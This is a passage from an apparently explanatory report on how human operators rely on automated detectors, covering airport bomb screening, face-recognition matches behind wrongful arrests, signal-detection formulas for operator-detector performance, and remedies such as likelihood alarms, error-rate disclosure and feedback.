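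Better evidence comes from the bombs that the detector missed. Screeners found 90% to 93% of all bombs, depending on the group. Even if they found every bomb the detector marked, they must have found at least 60% to 72% of the unmarked ones, compared with 18% to 40% in the 2022 experiment. The two detectors had the same hit rate and similar false-alarm rates. The main difference was that the bombs in the later experiment were not built into electronic devices, so trained screeners could recognise their wires and other parts. Screeners therefore seem much more likely to miss what the detector misses when they can't recognise the target themselves. Buyers should look for over-trust with targets that are hard to recognise unaided, and with items outside the detector's scope that are likely to appear in the same image as a false alarm.

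### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Detectives who accept a wrong face-recognition match make a commission error with far worse consequences than a needless bag search. In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The cases below come largely from lawsuits filed by the people arrested, so some details are allegations.

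Dillon, the Florida man, was arrested in 2023 on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, and was later cleared. He told police that he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News, the key evidence they used against his alibi was that software had matched his photograph to an image of the suspect. Police should instead use an alibi to test a match, because an alibi doesn't depend on what anybody looks like. If they use the match to reject the alibi, they have nothing left to test the match with.

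In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A detective ran an image from the bank's security camera through face-recognition software, which returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile, according to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026). The lawsuit alleges that the detective settled on Osorio without further investigation, although his haircut, head shape and facial features differed from the suspect's. If that is right, the detective did not rule out the second man, compare the photographs carefully, or find out where Osorio had been that day. Finding out where he had been would have cleared him. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed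 that he had not been at the bank.

Florence's police department already had a policy that a match is only a lead and cannot establish a suspect's identity. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit and held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion. The ruling does not settle what the detective did. But if the allegations are true, the case shows that a written rule to verify matches is not enough when nothing stops an officer from acting on an unverified one.

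A match can also look more certain as it passes from one person to another. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 after facial recognition software linked her to a series of bank frauds. She spent six months in jail for crimes she says she did not commit. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective there (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). The marshals had not investigated the frauds, and they probably had little reason to ask how investigators had identified her.

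Comparing the two faces again is a weaker check than it seems, because the software selects for resemblance. Suppose it wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. A search of 10 million photographs would return about ten innocent people. If the culprit is also in the database, the PPV is about 9%, and if not, it is zero. All ten would resemble the suspect, so a detective who looks at the photographs is likely to accept the match. Phone records, card payments or a call to an employer would provide independent evidence.

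The order in which software lists its candidates can also mislead operators. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, by Pearson, Dror and colleagues, cites research on automated fingerprint searches. Examiners wrongly accepted more of the prints near the top of the list and wrongly rejected more of the true matches further down.

Detectives might be just as careless with a tip from a person, and Pearson and colleagues' own experiment gives some support for this. They asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated. Each face came with guidance that was right only half the time. One group was told the guidance came from an AI system, and the other that it came from people. Anyone who ignored it would have agreed with it on about 40 faces. Participants agreed with the AI guidance on 48.4 faces on average and with the human guidance on 46.9,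 a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, a more positive attitude to AI was linked to being worse at telling real faces from generated ones. In the human group, general trust in people showed no such link. Participants received the same payment however they answered, so a detective should have more reason to be careful.

We can't tell from these arrests how often detectives trust matches too much, because a detective who checks an alibi and drops the suspect creates no lawsuit or news story. To estimate a rate, a police force would have to record every match, what its officers did to verify it, and whether it was correct.

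### Whether complacency is the operator's fault

An operator who seldom checks a reliable detector may be dividing their attention sensibly, although the word "complacency" suggests laziness. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and criticise researchers who infer complacency only when an operator misses a failure, since that defines complacency by the result it is meant to explain. A fairer test compares how often operators check with how often they should, which requires working out how valuable a check is.

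If a checkpoint used a detector with the hit rate of 0.75 and false-alarm rate of 0.09 from the 2022 experiment, and one bag in 10,000 contained a bomb, about one unmarked bag in 36,000 would contain a bomb. If five more seconds on each unmarked bag revealed a fifth of those bombs, screeners would spend about 250 extra hours searching for each additional bomb they found. That would be well worthwhile for the airport, but an individual screener, who has a queue of passengers and a 15-second limit, would almost never find a bomb through the extra effort.

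The screener may therefore be acting reasonably in a badly designed job. Parasuraman and Riley would describe the job's design as abuse of automation by designers and managers. Telling screeners to be more vigilant would do little, because they would still have the same queue and time limit.

Operators can also become more complacent while the checkpoint becomes safer. Suppose that screeners send every marked bag to secondary search and find 40% of the unmarked bombs. With a detector that marks 75% of bombs, they miss 15 out of 100. If the airport buys a detector that marks 95%, and the screeners relax so much that they find only 18% of the unmarked bombs, they miss about 4. Most people would accept that trade, but the benefit depends on attackers not knowing which bombs the detector misses. If attackers found out and used only those, screeners would miss 82 out of 100 with the new detector,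 compared with 60 with the old one, and the airport would be less safe.

Limited attention is a much weaker defence for the detectives. They did not have to decide in seconds, and the checks took little work compared with the harm they could prevent. Suppose that one match in twenty is wrong and that checking where a suspect was takes four hours. Detectives would then spend 80 hours on checks for each wrongful arrest they prevented, while Lipps spent more than 4,000 hours in jail.

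## Measuring how well the operator and the detector perform together

A police force that logged every face-recognition match, check and outcome would learn how often its detectives were wrong, but not whether they could have done better with the same software. To judge that, an evaluator needs to know the best result the operator and detector could reach together, which signal detection theory offers a way to calculate.

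### The contingent cutoff

An operator ideally uses a yes-or-no detector by keeping two thresholds, a low one for cases with an alarm and a high one for cases without, a rule called the contingent cutoff. Suppose half of the bags a screener checks contain a target, and the detector has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. A bag the detector marks then has a 90% chance of containing a target before the screener looks at the image. If a miss and a needless search are equally bad, the screener should stop a marked bag unless its image is more than nine times as typical of harmless bags as of bags with targets. The screener should let an unmarked bag through unless its image is more than nine times as typical of bags with targets as of harmless bags.

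The general rule extends the one for setting a detector's own threshold. The operator's threshold is a likelihood ratio, β, and the detector's output changes it. With H for the detector's hit rate, F for its false-alarm rate and p for the base rate:

β after an alarm = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × F / H

β after silence = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − F) / (1 − H)

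Only the last factor differs between the two lines, and it depends on the detector alone. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) therefore conclude in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that the base rate and the costs move both thresholds together, while the detector's quality determines the gap between them.

The next step is to express each β as a threshold c, the measure of reluctance to report a target, using the operator's unaided d′:

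c = ln β / d′

Formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology article, then give the pair's error rates. The function Φ, the inverse of z, converts a distance in standard deviations back into a proportion.

pair's hit rate = H × Φ(d′/2 − c after an alarm) + (1 − H) × Φ(d′/2 − c after silence)

pair's false-alarm rate = F × Φ(−d′/2 − c after an alarm) + (1 − F) × Φ(−d′/2 − c after silence)

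In the first formula, the first term covers the targets the detector marks, and the second covers those it misses. The two rates then give the pair's d′ in the usual way.

An operator with an unaided d′ of 1.5 gets 77% of cases right. With the detector above, β is 1/9 after an alarm and 9 after silence, so c should be −1.46 after an alarm and 1.46 after silence. The pair's hit rate is then 0.90 × 0.987 + 0.10 × 0.237, or 0.912, and its false-alarm rate is 0.088. That gives a d′ of 2.70, compared with 2.56 for the detector alone.

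The table shows what happens if the same operator moves the threshold too little or too much. The weak detector has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30.

| Shift in threshold | Pair's d′ with the strong detector (2.56 alone) | Pair's d′ with the weak detector (1.05 alone) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Half the ideal | 2.44 | 1.67 |
| Ideal | 2.70 | 1.73 |
| Double | 2.58 | 1.58 |
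| Triple | 2.56 | 1.33 |

With the strong detector, an operator who shifts only half as far as they should makes the pair perform worse than the detector alone. Shifting too far does little harm, because the operator ends up copying a good detector. With the weak detector, shifting too little hardly matters, but an operator who shifts three times as far as they should does worse than they would alone.

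Even the ideal operator adds little to the strong detector. In 1,000 cases, the pair makes 88 errors and the detector alone makes 100. Meyer and Kuchar found that the gain is largest when the two are about equally good. For example, an operator and a detector that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, but an operator with a d′ of 1 raises a detector's d′ of 2 only to about 2.06. They offer a quick estimate for a buyer who knows both values:

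best d′ for the pair ≈ √(operator's d′² + detector's d′² − 0.3 × operator's d′ × detector's d′)

For the example, this gives 2.77, which is slightly too high. The estimate assumes the detector's threshold has been tuned to suit the pair. All these calculations also assume the operator and the detector make their errors independently, so they overstate what a detector that makes humanlike errors can add.

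### How far people fall short

In experiments, people usually shift too little. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked students and other young adults whether images made of orange and blue dots contained more orange or more blue. The mix was 52 to 48, so the task was hard. In each of three experiments, participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They knew the aid's accuracy and learned after every image whether their own answer had been right.

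In the first experiment, the aid raised participants' hit rate from 0.82 to 0.90 and lowered their false-alarm rate from 0.14 to 0.10. They would have done better by copying the aid, which alone would have had a hit rate of about 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.07. Across all three experiments, participants' d′ was 0.54 higher with the aid than without it, but 0.69 below the ideal. Their thresholds averaged −0.54 after one answer from the aid and 0.60 after the other, while the ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19. Participants therefore shifted their thresholds about half as far as they should have, much like the operator in the second row of the table. Awarding points for correct answers in the third experiment made no clear difference.

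Instead of weighing the aid's answer each time, people might accept it on some images and ignore it on others. This model fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data about as well as small shifts did. The distinction matters in practice because an operator who shifts too little overrules the detector mainly when the image is clear, whereas one who ignores it at random is just as likely to overrule it when the image is ambiguous. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) compared the two models on a task with numerical readings and found that a mixture of both fitted best.

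Results were worse with X-ray images. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), Boskemper and colleagues had participants look for a knife in images of passenger baggage, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the participants' performance with that of several strategies, and it came closest to the worst one, which was to toss a coin whenever the person and the aid disagreed. In the worked example, tossing a coin would give the pair a d′ of 1.96, far below the detector's 2.56. The results changed little when the researchers varied when the aid gave its answer, how certain participants were about the target, or how common targets were.

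Face matching shows the same pattern. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed them and found that people with the system's help consistently did worse than the system alone, and again came closest to the least efficient strategies. They would have done better by always accepting the system's answer. The detectives in the wrongful arrests apparently accepted matches too readily, but their matches came from searches of large databases, where a match is much more likely to be wrong than when an accurate system compares two photographs.

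People seem to work less efficiently with a detector than with another person. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that people using an aid whose d′ was 3 were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together. The problem extends beyond still images. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants who judged a changing situation with an automated aid also did better than people alone but worse than the aid alone.

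The more accurate the detector, the further people fall short of using it ideally. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) describes another experiment with the coloured dots, using aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Participants came closest to the ideal with the 60% aid, but only because ideal use of such a poor aid means giving it very little weight. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues (2025) varied both the aid's accuracy and the difficulty of the task for 127 participants. They report that people fell furthest short of the ideal with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task.

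The formula for c helps explain both results. For an operator with a d′ of 1.5, the ideal shift is 1.46 when the detector is right 90% of the time and 1.96 when it is right 95% of the time. If a harder task halves the operator's d′, the ideal shift for the 90% detector doubles to 2.93. People who don't adjust enough will therefore fall further short of the ideal shift when the detector is more accurate or the task is harder.

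Most of these participants were not professionals, and the tasks were short. Evidence on certified screeners is more limited. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an aid improved detection by novices but not by certified screeners, whose d′ was already much higher (an average of 2.31, compared with 1.32 for novices). The certified screeners may have underused the aid, or it may have had little to offer them. The screeners Huegli and colleagues tested in 2022 found fewer bombs than their detector had marked, which is a clearer sign of disuse.

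### Why a 70% rule is not enough

Buyers would like to know how accurate a detector must be to be worth having. In a 2007 review of experiments on imperfect automation, Wickens and Dixon concluded that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time tends to leave people worse off than no aid. Wickens and Colcombe put the limit at about 75%, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.35 for a detector that produces misses and false alarms equally often. They noted that people may keep depending on an aid below that limit even when they would do better to ignore it.

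The rule is a fair warning about how people behave. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which participants gave good aids too little weight but still responded to signals that carried no information. If people adjust their responses by a moderate amount whatever the detector's quality, they will underuse good detectors and overuse bad ones, and detectors below some level of quality between the two will do harm.

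The accuracy at which a detector breaks even depends on the operator. Suppose an operator always shifts the criterion by 0.73, half the ideal for the 90% detector, and half of all cases are targets. To break even, the detector has to be right 63% of the time if the operator's unaided d′ is 1.5, and 71% of the time if it is 2.5. For an operator who gets only 60% right alone, a detector that is right 65% of the time would help even if the operator copied it blindly, although it falls short of the 70% rule. These break-even points are only illustrations, because people do adjust somewhat to a detector's accuracy, as Bartlett's participants did with the 60% aid.

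Accuracy also doesn't show how good the detector is. The detector in the first test of 1,000 bags got 89% right, with a d′ of 2.12, and found 80 of the 100 targets. A detector with a hit rate of 0.35 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 would also get 89% right, but its d′ is only 1.26 and it would find 35 targets. A buyer should therefore compare the d′ of the detector, the operator and the pair.

### How to measure the pair

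Operators should first judge a set of images without the detector, under the time limit and with the other duties they have at work. Evaluators should record results separately for each target type, because a detector built for explosives isn't meant to find knives. They should then run the detector alone on the same kinds of images and record its hit and false-alarm rates. Finally, the operators should judge a matching set with the detector switched on.

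Practice can distort the comparison if everyone works unaided first. Participants in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* were right 70% of the time in one unaided block, 84% in another, and 81% to 82% with automation. The automation appears to add 11 or 12 percentage points if compared with the 70% block, but to take away 2 or 3 if compared with the 84% block. Half the operators should therefore begin with the detector and half without it, and the two image sets should also be swapped between the aided and unaided conditions.

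An airport that already uses a detector should repeat the unaided test from time to time. When participants in the hostile-intentions experiment suddenly lost the aid, they showed little sign of having learned to do the task themselves. A baseline measured before the detector was installed may therefore be a poor predictor of how well screeners would perform if it broke down.

The pair's overall d′ shows whether there is a problem. Splitting the results by whether the detector was right gives four groups of cases and shows where the problem is. The table shows the share of bags that the operator from the worked example would stop in each group.

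| Detector's output | Operator alone | With half the ideal shift | With the ideal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarm | 77% | 93% | 99% |
| False alarm | 23% | 49% | 76% |
| Target missed by the detector | 77% | 51% | 24% |
| Harmless bag, no alarm | 23% | 7% | 1% |

The ideal operator accepts three-quarters of the false alarms and overlooks three-quarters of the targets that the detector missed. An evaluator who looked only at those two rows would diagnose severe misuse and might train the operator to be more sceptical, which would make the operator and detector perform worse together. When the detector is right 90% of the time, an operator who accepts nearly all its correct answers will also accept many of its errors. The ideal figures would be different at a checkpoint where targets are rare and misses do great harm, so the evaluator has to calculate them using the base rate and the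 harm from each kind of error that applied in the test.

Many researchers define good use of automated advice as accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticise this definition in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. By that standard, a person seems to rely on the machine too much if most of the pair's losses come from accepting wrong advice. But the pair may still do worse than the machine alone, which suggests that the person follows its advice too little.

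The evaluator can diagnose the problem better from the thresholds. In the first two rows, the half-shifting operator has a hit rate of 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of 0.49 on marked bags, so c is −0.73. The other two rows give a c of 0.73. The operator's c was zero when working alone, so compliance and reliance are both 0.73, when both should be 1.46. If only compliance had been too low, the evaluator would look for a cry-wolf effect, whereas complacency would be the more likely problem if reliance had been too high.

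Measuring d′ separately for cases where the detector was right and cases where it was wrong is less informative. Any operator who gives the detector some weight, including the ideal operator, will have the highest d′ when it is right, a lower d′ without it, and the lowest when it is wrong. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports this pattern in an experiment on searching for rare cancers.

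Operators can also follow a detector the right number of times but on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate this loss from the loss caused by following the detector too often or too seldom, using the cases where the person and the machine disagree. In the worked example, the ideal operator sides with the detector in 87% of disagreements and gets 91.2% of all cases right. The half-shifting operator sides with it in 60%, always on the images they are least sure about, and gets 88.8% right. An operator who sided with it in a random 60% of disagreements would get 84.9% right, losing 2.4 points by following the detector too seldom and another 3.9 by following it on the wrong cases.

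This analysis requires knowing what the operator would have decided alone. One way to find out is to ask for an answer before and after showing the detector's output. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) classifies the possible combinations of first judgement, machine advice and final decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts taking good advice as a hit and taking bad advice as a false alarm, so d′ can measure how well people tell good advice from bad. However, at a checkpoint the frame usually appears with the image, and people who have already committed to an answer may be slower to change it. The two-step test is therefore better for diagnosis than for predicting performance in service.

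These measurements are harder to make with good detectors, because there are few errors to study. If a test has 100 targets and the detector marks 90, researchers can observe how each operator responds to a miss on only 10 images. Testing 30 operators yields 300 decisions, but if everyone sees the same 10 images, a few unusual ones could determine the result. It is better to give different operators different images. Adding detector errors to the test would also help, but operators might notice and start to trust the detector less.

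Small counts create a technical problem too. If an operator finds all 20 marked targets, the hit rate is 1 and z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds half a case to the hits and one to the number of targets:

corrected hit rate = (hits + 0.5) / (targets + 1)

The operator's hit rate becomes 20.5 / 21, or 0.976. The false-alarm rate needs the same correction. For X-ray images, the evaluator should also report d_a. The ideal values above assume that targets vary as much as harmless bags do, so small departures from those values are not a concern.

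### Why trust questionnaires are no substitute

Asking operators how much they trust the detector is far easier, but their answers poorly predict how much they rely on it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. Even the correlation of 0.31 between trust and reliance in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment leaves about 90% of the variation in reliance unexplained.

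Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that one reason is that operators see themselves and the aid as a team and want to contribute, so they add their own judgement even when it makes the result worse.

Even a perfect correlation would not solve the problem, because a trust rating has no correct value. Suppose every operator who rates a detector 8 out of 10 shifts their threshold by 0.73. In the worked example, that is half the ideal shift for the strong detector, which is disuse, and more than the ideal shift for the weak one, which is misuse.

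Questioning operators is more useful for explaining behaviour that the evaluator has already measured. If operators comply too little, the evaluator can ask them what share of the alarms they think are true and compare their answers with the positive predictive value. Operators who guess 20% when the true figure is 60% have a false belief about the detector. Those who guess 60% and still dismiss most alarms have some other reason, such as pressure from the queue.

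### Threat image projection

With threat image projection, an airport can calculate the combined hit rate of screener and detector during normal work, because it knows which images contain a recorded target. Real targets appear too rarely to give a reliable rate, and a test before installation can't show how screeners will behave after a year in service. The false-alarm rate comes from ordinary bags, since hardly any of them contain a real target.

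The airport has to make sure the detector treats projected items as it would real ones. If the software inserts a bomb after the detector has analysed the bag, there may be no frame around it. Every projected bomb would then look like a detector miss, and screeners would learn that the absence of a frame means little. If the software framed every projected bomb, they would learn that a bag without a frame contains no bomb. The airport could avoid both problems by running its library of images through the detector first and showing frames only on the items the detector marks.

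Measuring a screener's response to detector misses takes many shifts. Suppose 1% of images contain a projected bomb and a screener sees 1,000 images per shift. If the detector marks 75% of bombs, the screener gets two or three unmarked ones per shift and needs about 40 shifts to see 100, which is enough to estimate the screener's hit rate on them to within about 10 percentage points. If the detector marks 95%, this takes about 200 shifts. Pooling results across a team is much faster, but it can hide individual screeners who have stopped checking unmarked bags.

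Projection also changes the behaviour it measures, because it raises the apparent base rate. At the checkpoint where one bag in 10,000 contained a target, one alarm in 1,250 was true. If 1% of images contain a projected target, and the detector responds to these as it would to real ones, about one alarm in 13 appears to be true. Screeners then have more reason to take alarms seriously and to keep searching unmarked bags, which is good for security. But hit rates recorded with projection running may overestimate performance at a checkpoint that doesn't use it, and an airport that switches it off to save time should expect both compliance and careful searching to decline.

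## Choosing what the alarm tells the operator, and how to train for it

An airport may learn from threat image projection that its screeners dismiss too many true alarms (disuse) or have stopped searching unmarked bags (misuse). It could forbid screeners to dismiss alarms at all. Less drastic remedies leave that decision to the screener and change what an alarm shows or how screeners learn to use it. Most of these remedies address disuse. Misuse has proved harder to correct, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

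### Likelihood alarms

A plain alarm marks a bag that barely exceeds the detector's threshold the same way as one that far exceeds it, so the operator can't tell from the alarm how strong the detector's evidence is. A likelihood alarm shows this with several grades, such as "warning" and "alarm". It is mainly used to reduce the cry-wolf effect, since operators can still trust the top grade after false warnings.

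The airport detector with a d′ of 2.12 could show a warning when a bag passes only its lenient threshold (hit rate 0.80, false-alarm rate 0.10) and an alarm when the bag also passes a stricter one (0.42 and 0.01). Warnings would then appear on 38% of targets and 9% of harmless bags. A warning would multiply the odds of a target by about 4, and an alarm would multiply them by 42. A single alarm at the lenient threshold would multiply them by 8 in both cases.

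The possible gain has a ceiling. An operator who could see the detector's exact evidence and weigh it perfectly would reach

best d′ with full evidence = √(operator's d′² + detector's d′²)

An operator with a d′ of 1.5 and a detector with a d′ of 2.56 can together reach a d′ of at most 2.97 with a graded alarm, compared with 2.70 with ideal use of a plain one. With a weak detector, whose d′ is 1.05, the limits are 1.83 and 1.73. Graded alarms are therefore worth having, but most of the loss in earlier experiments came from people using plain alarms badly.

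Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988. Participants did a tracking task while deciding whether a display of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, and a simulated monitoring system showed them how likely a signal was. Automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and adding the likelihood information did not necessarily require more attention. The experiment had only four participants.

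Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test, reported in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014). Sixty people ran a simulated chemical plant, working out orders for chemicals while a detector checked a container of the product every eight seconds. The plain and likelihood alarms had the same lower threshold, but the likelihood alarm split its signals into 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms per 100 containers. Of the red alarms, 14 were true. Half the participants could also click to see data that showed for certain whether a container was faulty.

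| Signal | Repaired, when no check was possible | Repaired without checking, when a check was possible | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarm | 67% | 1% | 92% |
| Red alarm | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| Amber warning | 31% | 1% | 92% |

People with the likelihood alarm made fewer wrong decisions when they could not check. When they could, both groups made equally few errors, but people with the plain alarm spent time checking nearly everything. The likelihood group completed more chemical orders in both cases. Wiczorek and Manzey concluded that grading the alerts had moved the cry-wolf effect from the alarms to the warnings without removing it.

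That move helps only if people can safely neglect warnings. In a million bags with 100 targets, the airport detector would give alarms on 42 targets and warnings on another 38. If screeners behaved like Wiczorek and Manzey's participants, acting on nearly every alarm and 31% of warnings, they would find about 54 targets and make 38,000 needless searches. Screeners who had a plain alarm and acted on it half the time would find 40 targets and make 50,000 needless searches. But 88% of the alarms in the experiment were true, whereas at this checkpoint only one alarm in 240 and one warning in 2,400 would be. If that led screeners to act on only half the alarms and a tenth of the warnings, they would find 25 targets, fewer than the 40 they would find with the plain alarm.

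If a screener obeys every alarm and ignores every warning, a likelihood alarm gives the same results as a plain alarm with the stricter threshold. A buyer should therefore compare the likelihood alarm with a stricter plain alarm as well as with the lenient one the supplier offers.

Other results are mixed. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) found that participants made the fewest wrong decisions with a four-grade system (counting silence as a grade), more with three grades, and the most with a plain alarm. But *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) found no benefit over plain alarms once checking the underlying data became more demanding. That is a bad sign for checkpoints, where the conclusive check is a search by hand. Wickens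 and Colcombe also found no benefit from a three-level alert for student pilots, though its levels reflected how near two aircraft would come to each other, which is more like urgency than the detector's confidence.

### The subway experiment with graded alarms

The most worrying result for likelihood alarms comes from the simulated subway checkpoint. Zhou had 18 graduate students each judge 100 X-ray images with a plain alarm and 100 with a likelihood alarm, with nine seconds for each image. Each group used a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and knew its accuracy. With the 90% detector, students reached a d′ of about 2.84 with the plain alarm but only 1.87 with the likelihood alarm. The detector alone had 2.56, so students using the likelihood alarm would have done better by copying the detector. At 70% and 80%, results with the two alarms did not differ significantly.

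Each reliability group contained only six people, so this result needs repeating before anyone bases a purchase on it. Two confused students could have produced it, since four scores of 2.5 and two of 0.6 would also average about 1.87. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the detector, reasoning that he had probably misunderstood or ignored the instructions. That rule is awkward because the experiment's main finding is that a group did worse than the detector.

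Zhou's explanation is that finer grades have little value when a detector is nearly always right, while the extra messages cause stress and confusion. The first part doesn't fit the design of the 90% detector, which gave these messages:

| Message | Images per 100 | Share with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 27 | 89% |
| Warning | 7 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 9 | 22% |
| Safe | 57 | 2% |

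A "possible safe" image was about twelve times as likely to contain a forbidden item as a "safe" one, so the distinction was well worth knowing. Students would have achieved a d′ of about 2.6 by stopping either only "danger" images or everything except "safe" ones. Their actual d′ was 1.87, which a poorly chosen cutoff alone can't explain. They must have overruled the messages on the wrong images or treated the same message differently from one image to the next. Confusion is a plausible reason, and more practice than the ten images they had might have helped.

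Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less accurate detectors and plain alarms for accurate ones. The advice for less accurate detectors rests mostly on what students said they preferred. Only one of the 15 comparisons of trust between alarm formats was statistically significant, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance alone. Until a larger experiment with professional screeners settles the question, a buyer who wants a likelihood alarm should use few grades, teach screeners what share of the alarms in each grade are true, and test whether the screeners do better than the detector alone.

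### Telling operators the error rates

Operators who are not told how often a detector errs have to guess from experience, and telling them could in principle correct both overtrust and distrust. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Seventy people from a Canadian university searched sonar images of the seafloor for mines, which appeared in half the images. The detector was right 83% of the time at both settings. At one setting it gave false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines, and at the other it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Before each block of images, the researchers told half the participants which setting was on and its false-alarm rate.

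The informed group trusted the detector more, and their readiness to report a mine stayed steady when its setting changed. Uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the detector did, although mines were no more common. Disclosure therefore seems to keep people from shifting their own threshold to match the detector's.

It did not help them tell mines from other objects. In both groups, d′ was lower with the setting that gave more false alarms than in the later block without a detector. The participants and the detector were about equally good, so by Meyer and Kuchar's estimate, the best possible d′ for the pair was about 2.6. That would mean getting 90% right, but they got 81% to 82%.

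One reason may be that the false-alarm rate is the wrong figure to disclose. Operators need to know how often a frame is right and how often an unmarked image contains something the detector missed.

| | 12% false alarms | 24% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mine after an alarm | 87% | 79% |
| Chance of a mine when there is no alarm | 20% | 12% |

Knocton and colleagues suggest testing the effect of telling operators the positive predictive value. Their script also said whether the detector might find more or fewer mines, but the version printed in the paper wrongly says it might find fewer at the setting that found more. If participants heard that version, they were misled about misses.

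Knowing how accurate a detector is doesn't ensure that people use that information well. Bartlett and McCarley's participants and the screeners Huegli and colleagues tested in 2022 all knew how accurate their detectors were but still underused them.

At a checkpoint, an accurate figure could increase disuse, because a screener who learns that one alarm in 1,250 is true may see no point in checking any of them. The airport should therefore explain how much worse a missed bomb is than a needless search. It should also give figures for each kind of object, since the overall false-alarm rate that screeners were told in the 2022 experiment did not show how often their detector marked harmless electronics. Such figures are safer than a general explanation of why a detector errs, which can raise trust whether or not the detector is reliable.

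### Feedback and practice

The clearest evidence that feedback reduces disuse comes from Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment with faulty products, where feedback improved students' results with the strong aid but not with the weak one. How far the students shifted their thresholds explains the improvement. For people with an unaided d′ of 1.79, the ideal shift with the strong aid is about 1.23 in each direction.

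| Average shift | Without feedback | With feedback | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong aid, after an alarm | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.23 |
| Strong aid, no alarm | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.23 |
| Weak aid, after an alarm | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| Weak aid, no alarm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

Feedback taught students how much to follow an aid on average, but not when to follow it. They gave the strong aid nearly the right weight, but their joint d′ of 2.48 was still below the 2.83 that an ideal operator would have reached, so they must sometimes have followed the aid on the wrong products. With the weak aid, their shifts were also close to ideal, yet their joint d′ stayed at 1.6, when ideal use would have brought it to nearly 2.0.

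Wiczorek and Meyer propose training operators to recognise cases that are hard for the detector but easy for them, and the reverse. They didn't test this training, but it addresses the remaining loss. An airport that has sorted its test images by how hard they are for people and for the detector can use them in such a course.

All the students, including those in the groups without feedback, had practised with their aid on 80 products and learned after each one whether they had been right. The benefit therefore came from feedback that continued during the main task. Training that ends before operators start work may not be enough, although 80 products is little practice compared with the many hours that screeners train.

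Continuing feedback is hard to provide at a checkpoint because nobody searches the marked bags that screeners clear. The searches that do take place nearly always find nothing, so even complete, accurate feedback could strengthen the cry-wolf effect by showing screeners mostly false alarms. Threat image projection is a better source of feedback because screeners can learn at once that they dismissed a true alarm on a projected bomb, or cleared an unmarked bag that contained one.

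### Practice with detector failures

There is little evidence that showing operators a detector's failures in training reduces complacency, although it is an obvious remedy because complacent operators rarely see a detector fail. In the spacecraft simulation by Reichenbach and colleagues, seeing the aid fail early made students check its later diagnoses only slightly more thoroughly, and students who had not seen it fail were hardly complacent.

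*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports a more discouraging result from four experiments with 131 participants. Participants sorted either abstract shapes into two types or pictures into real and AI-generated, first alone and then, in a second session, with advice they believed came from an AI system. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks of 24 images, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

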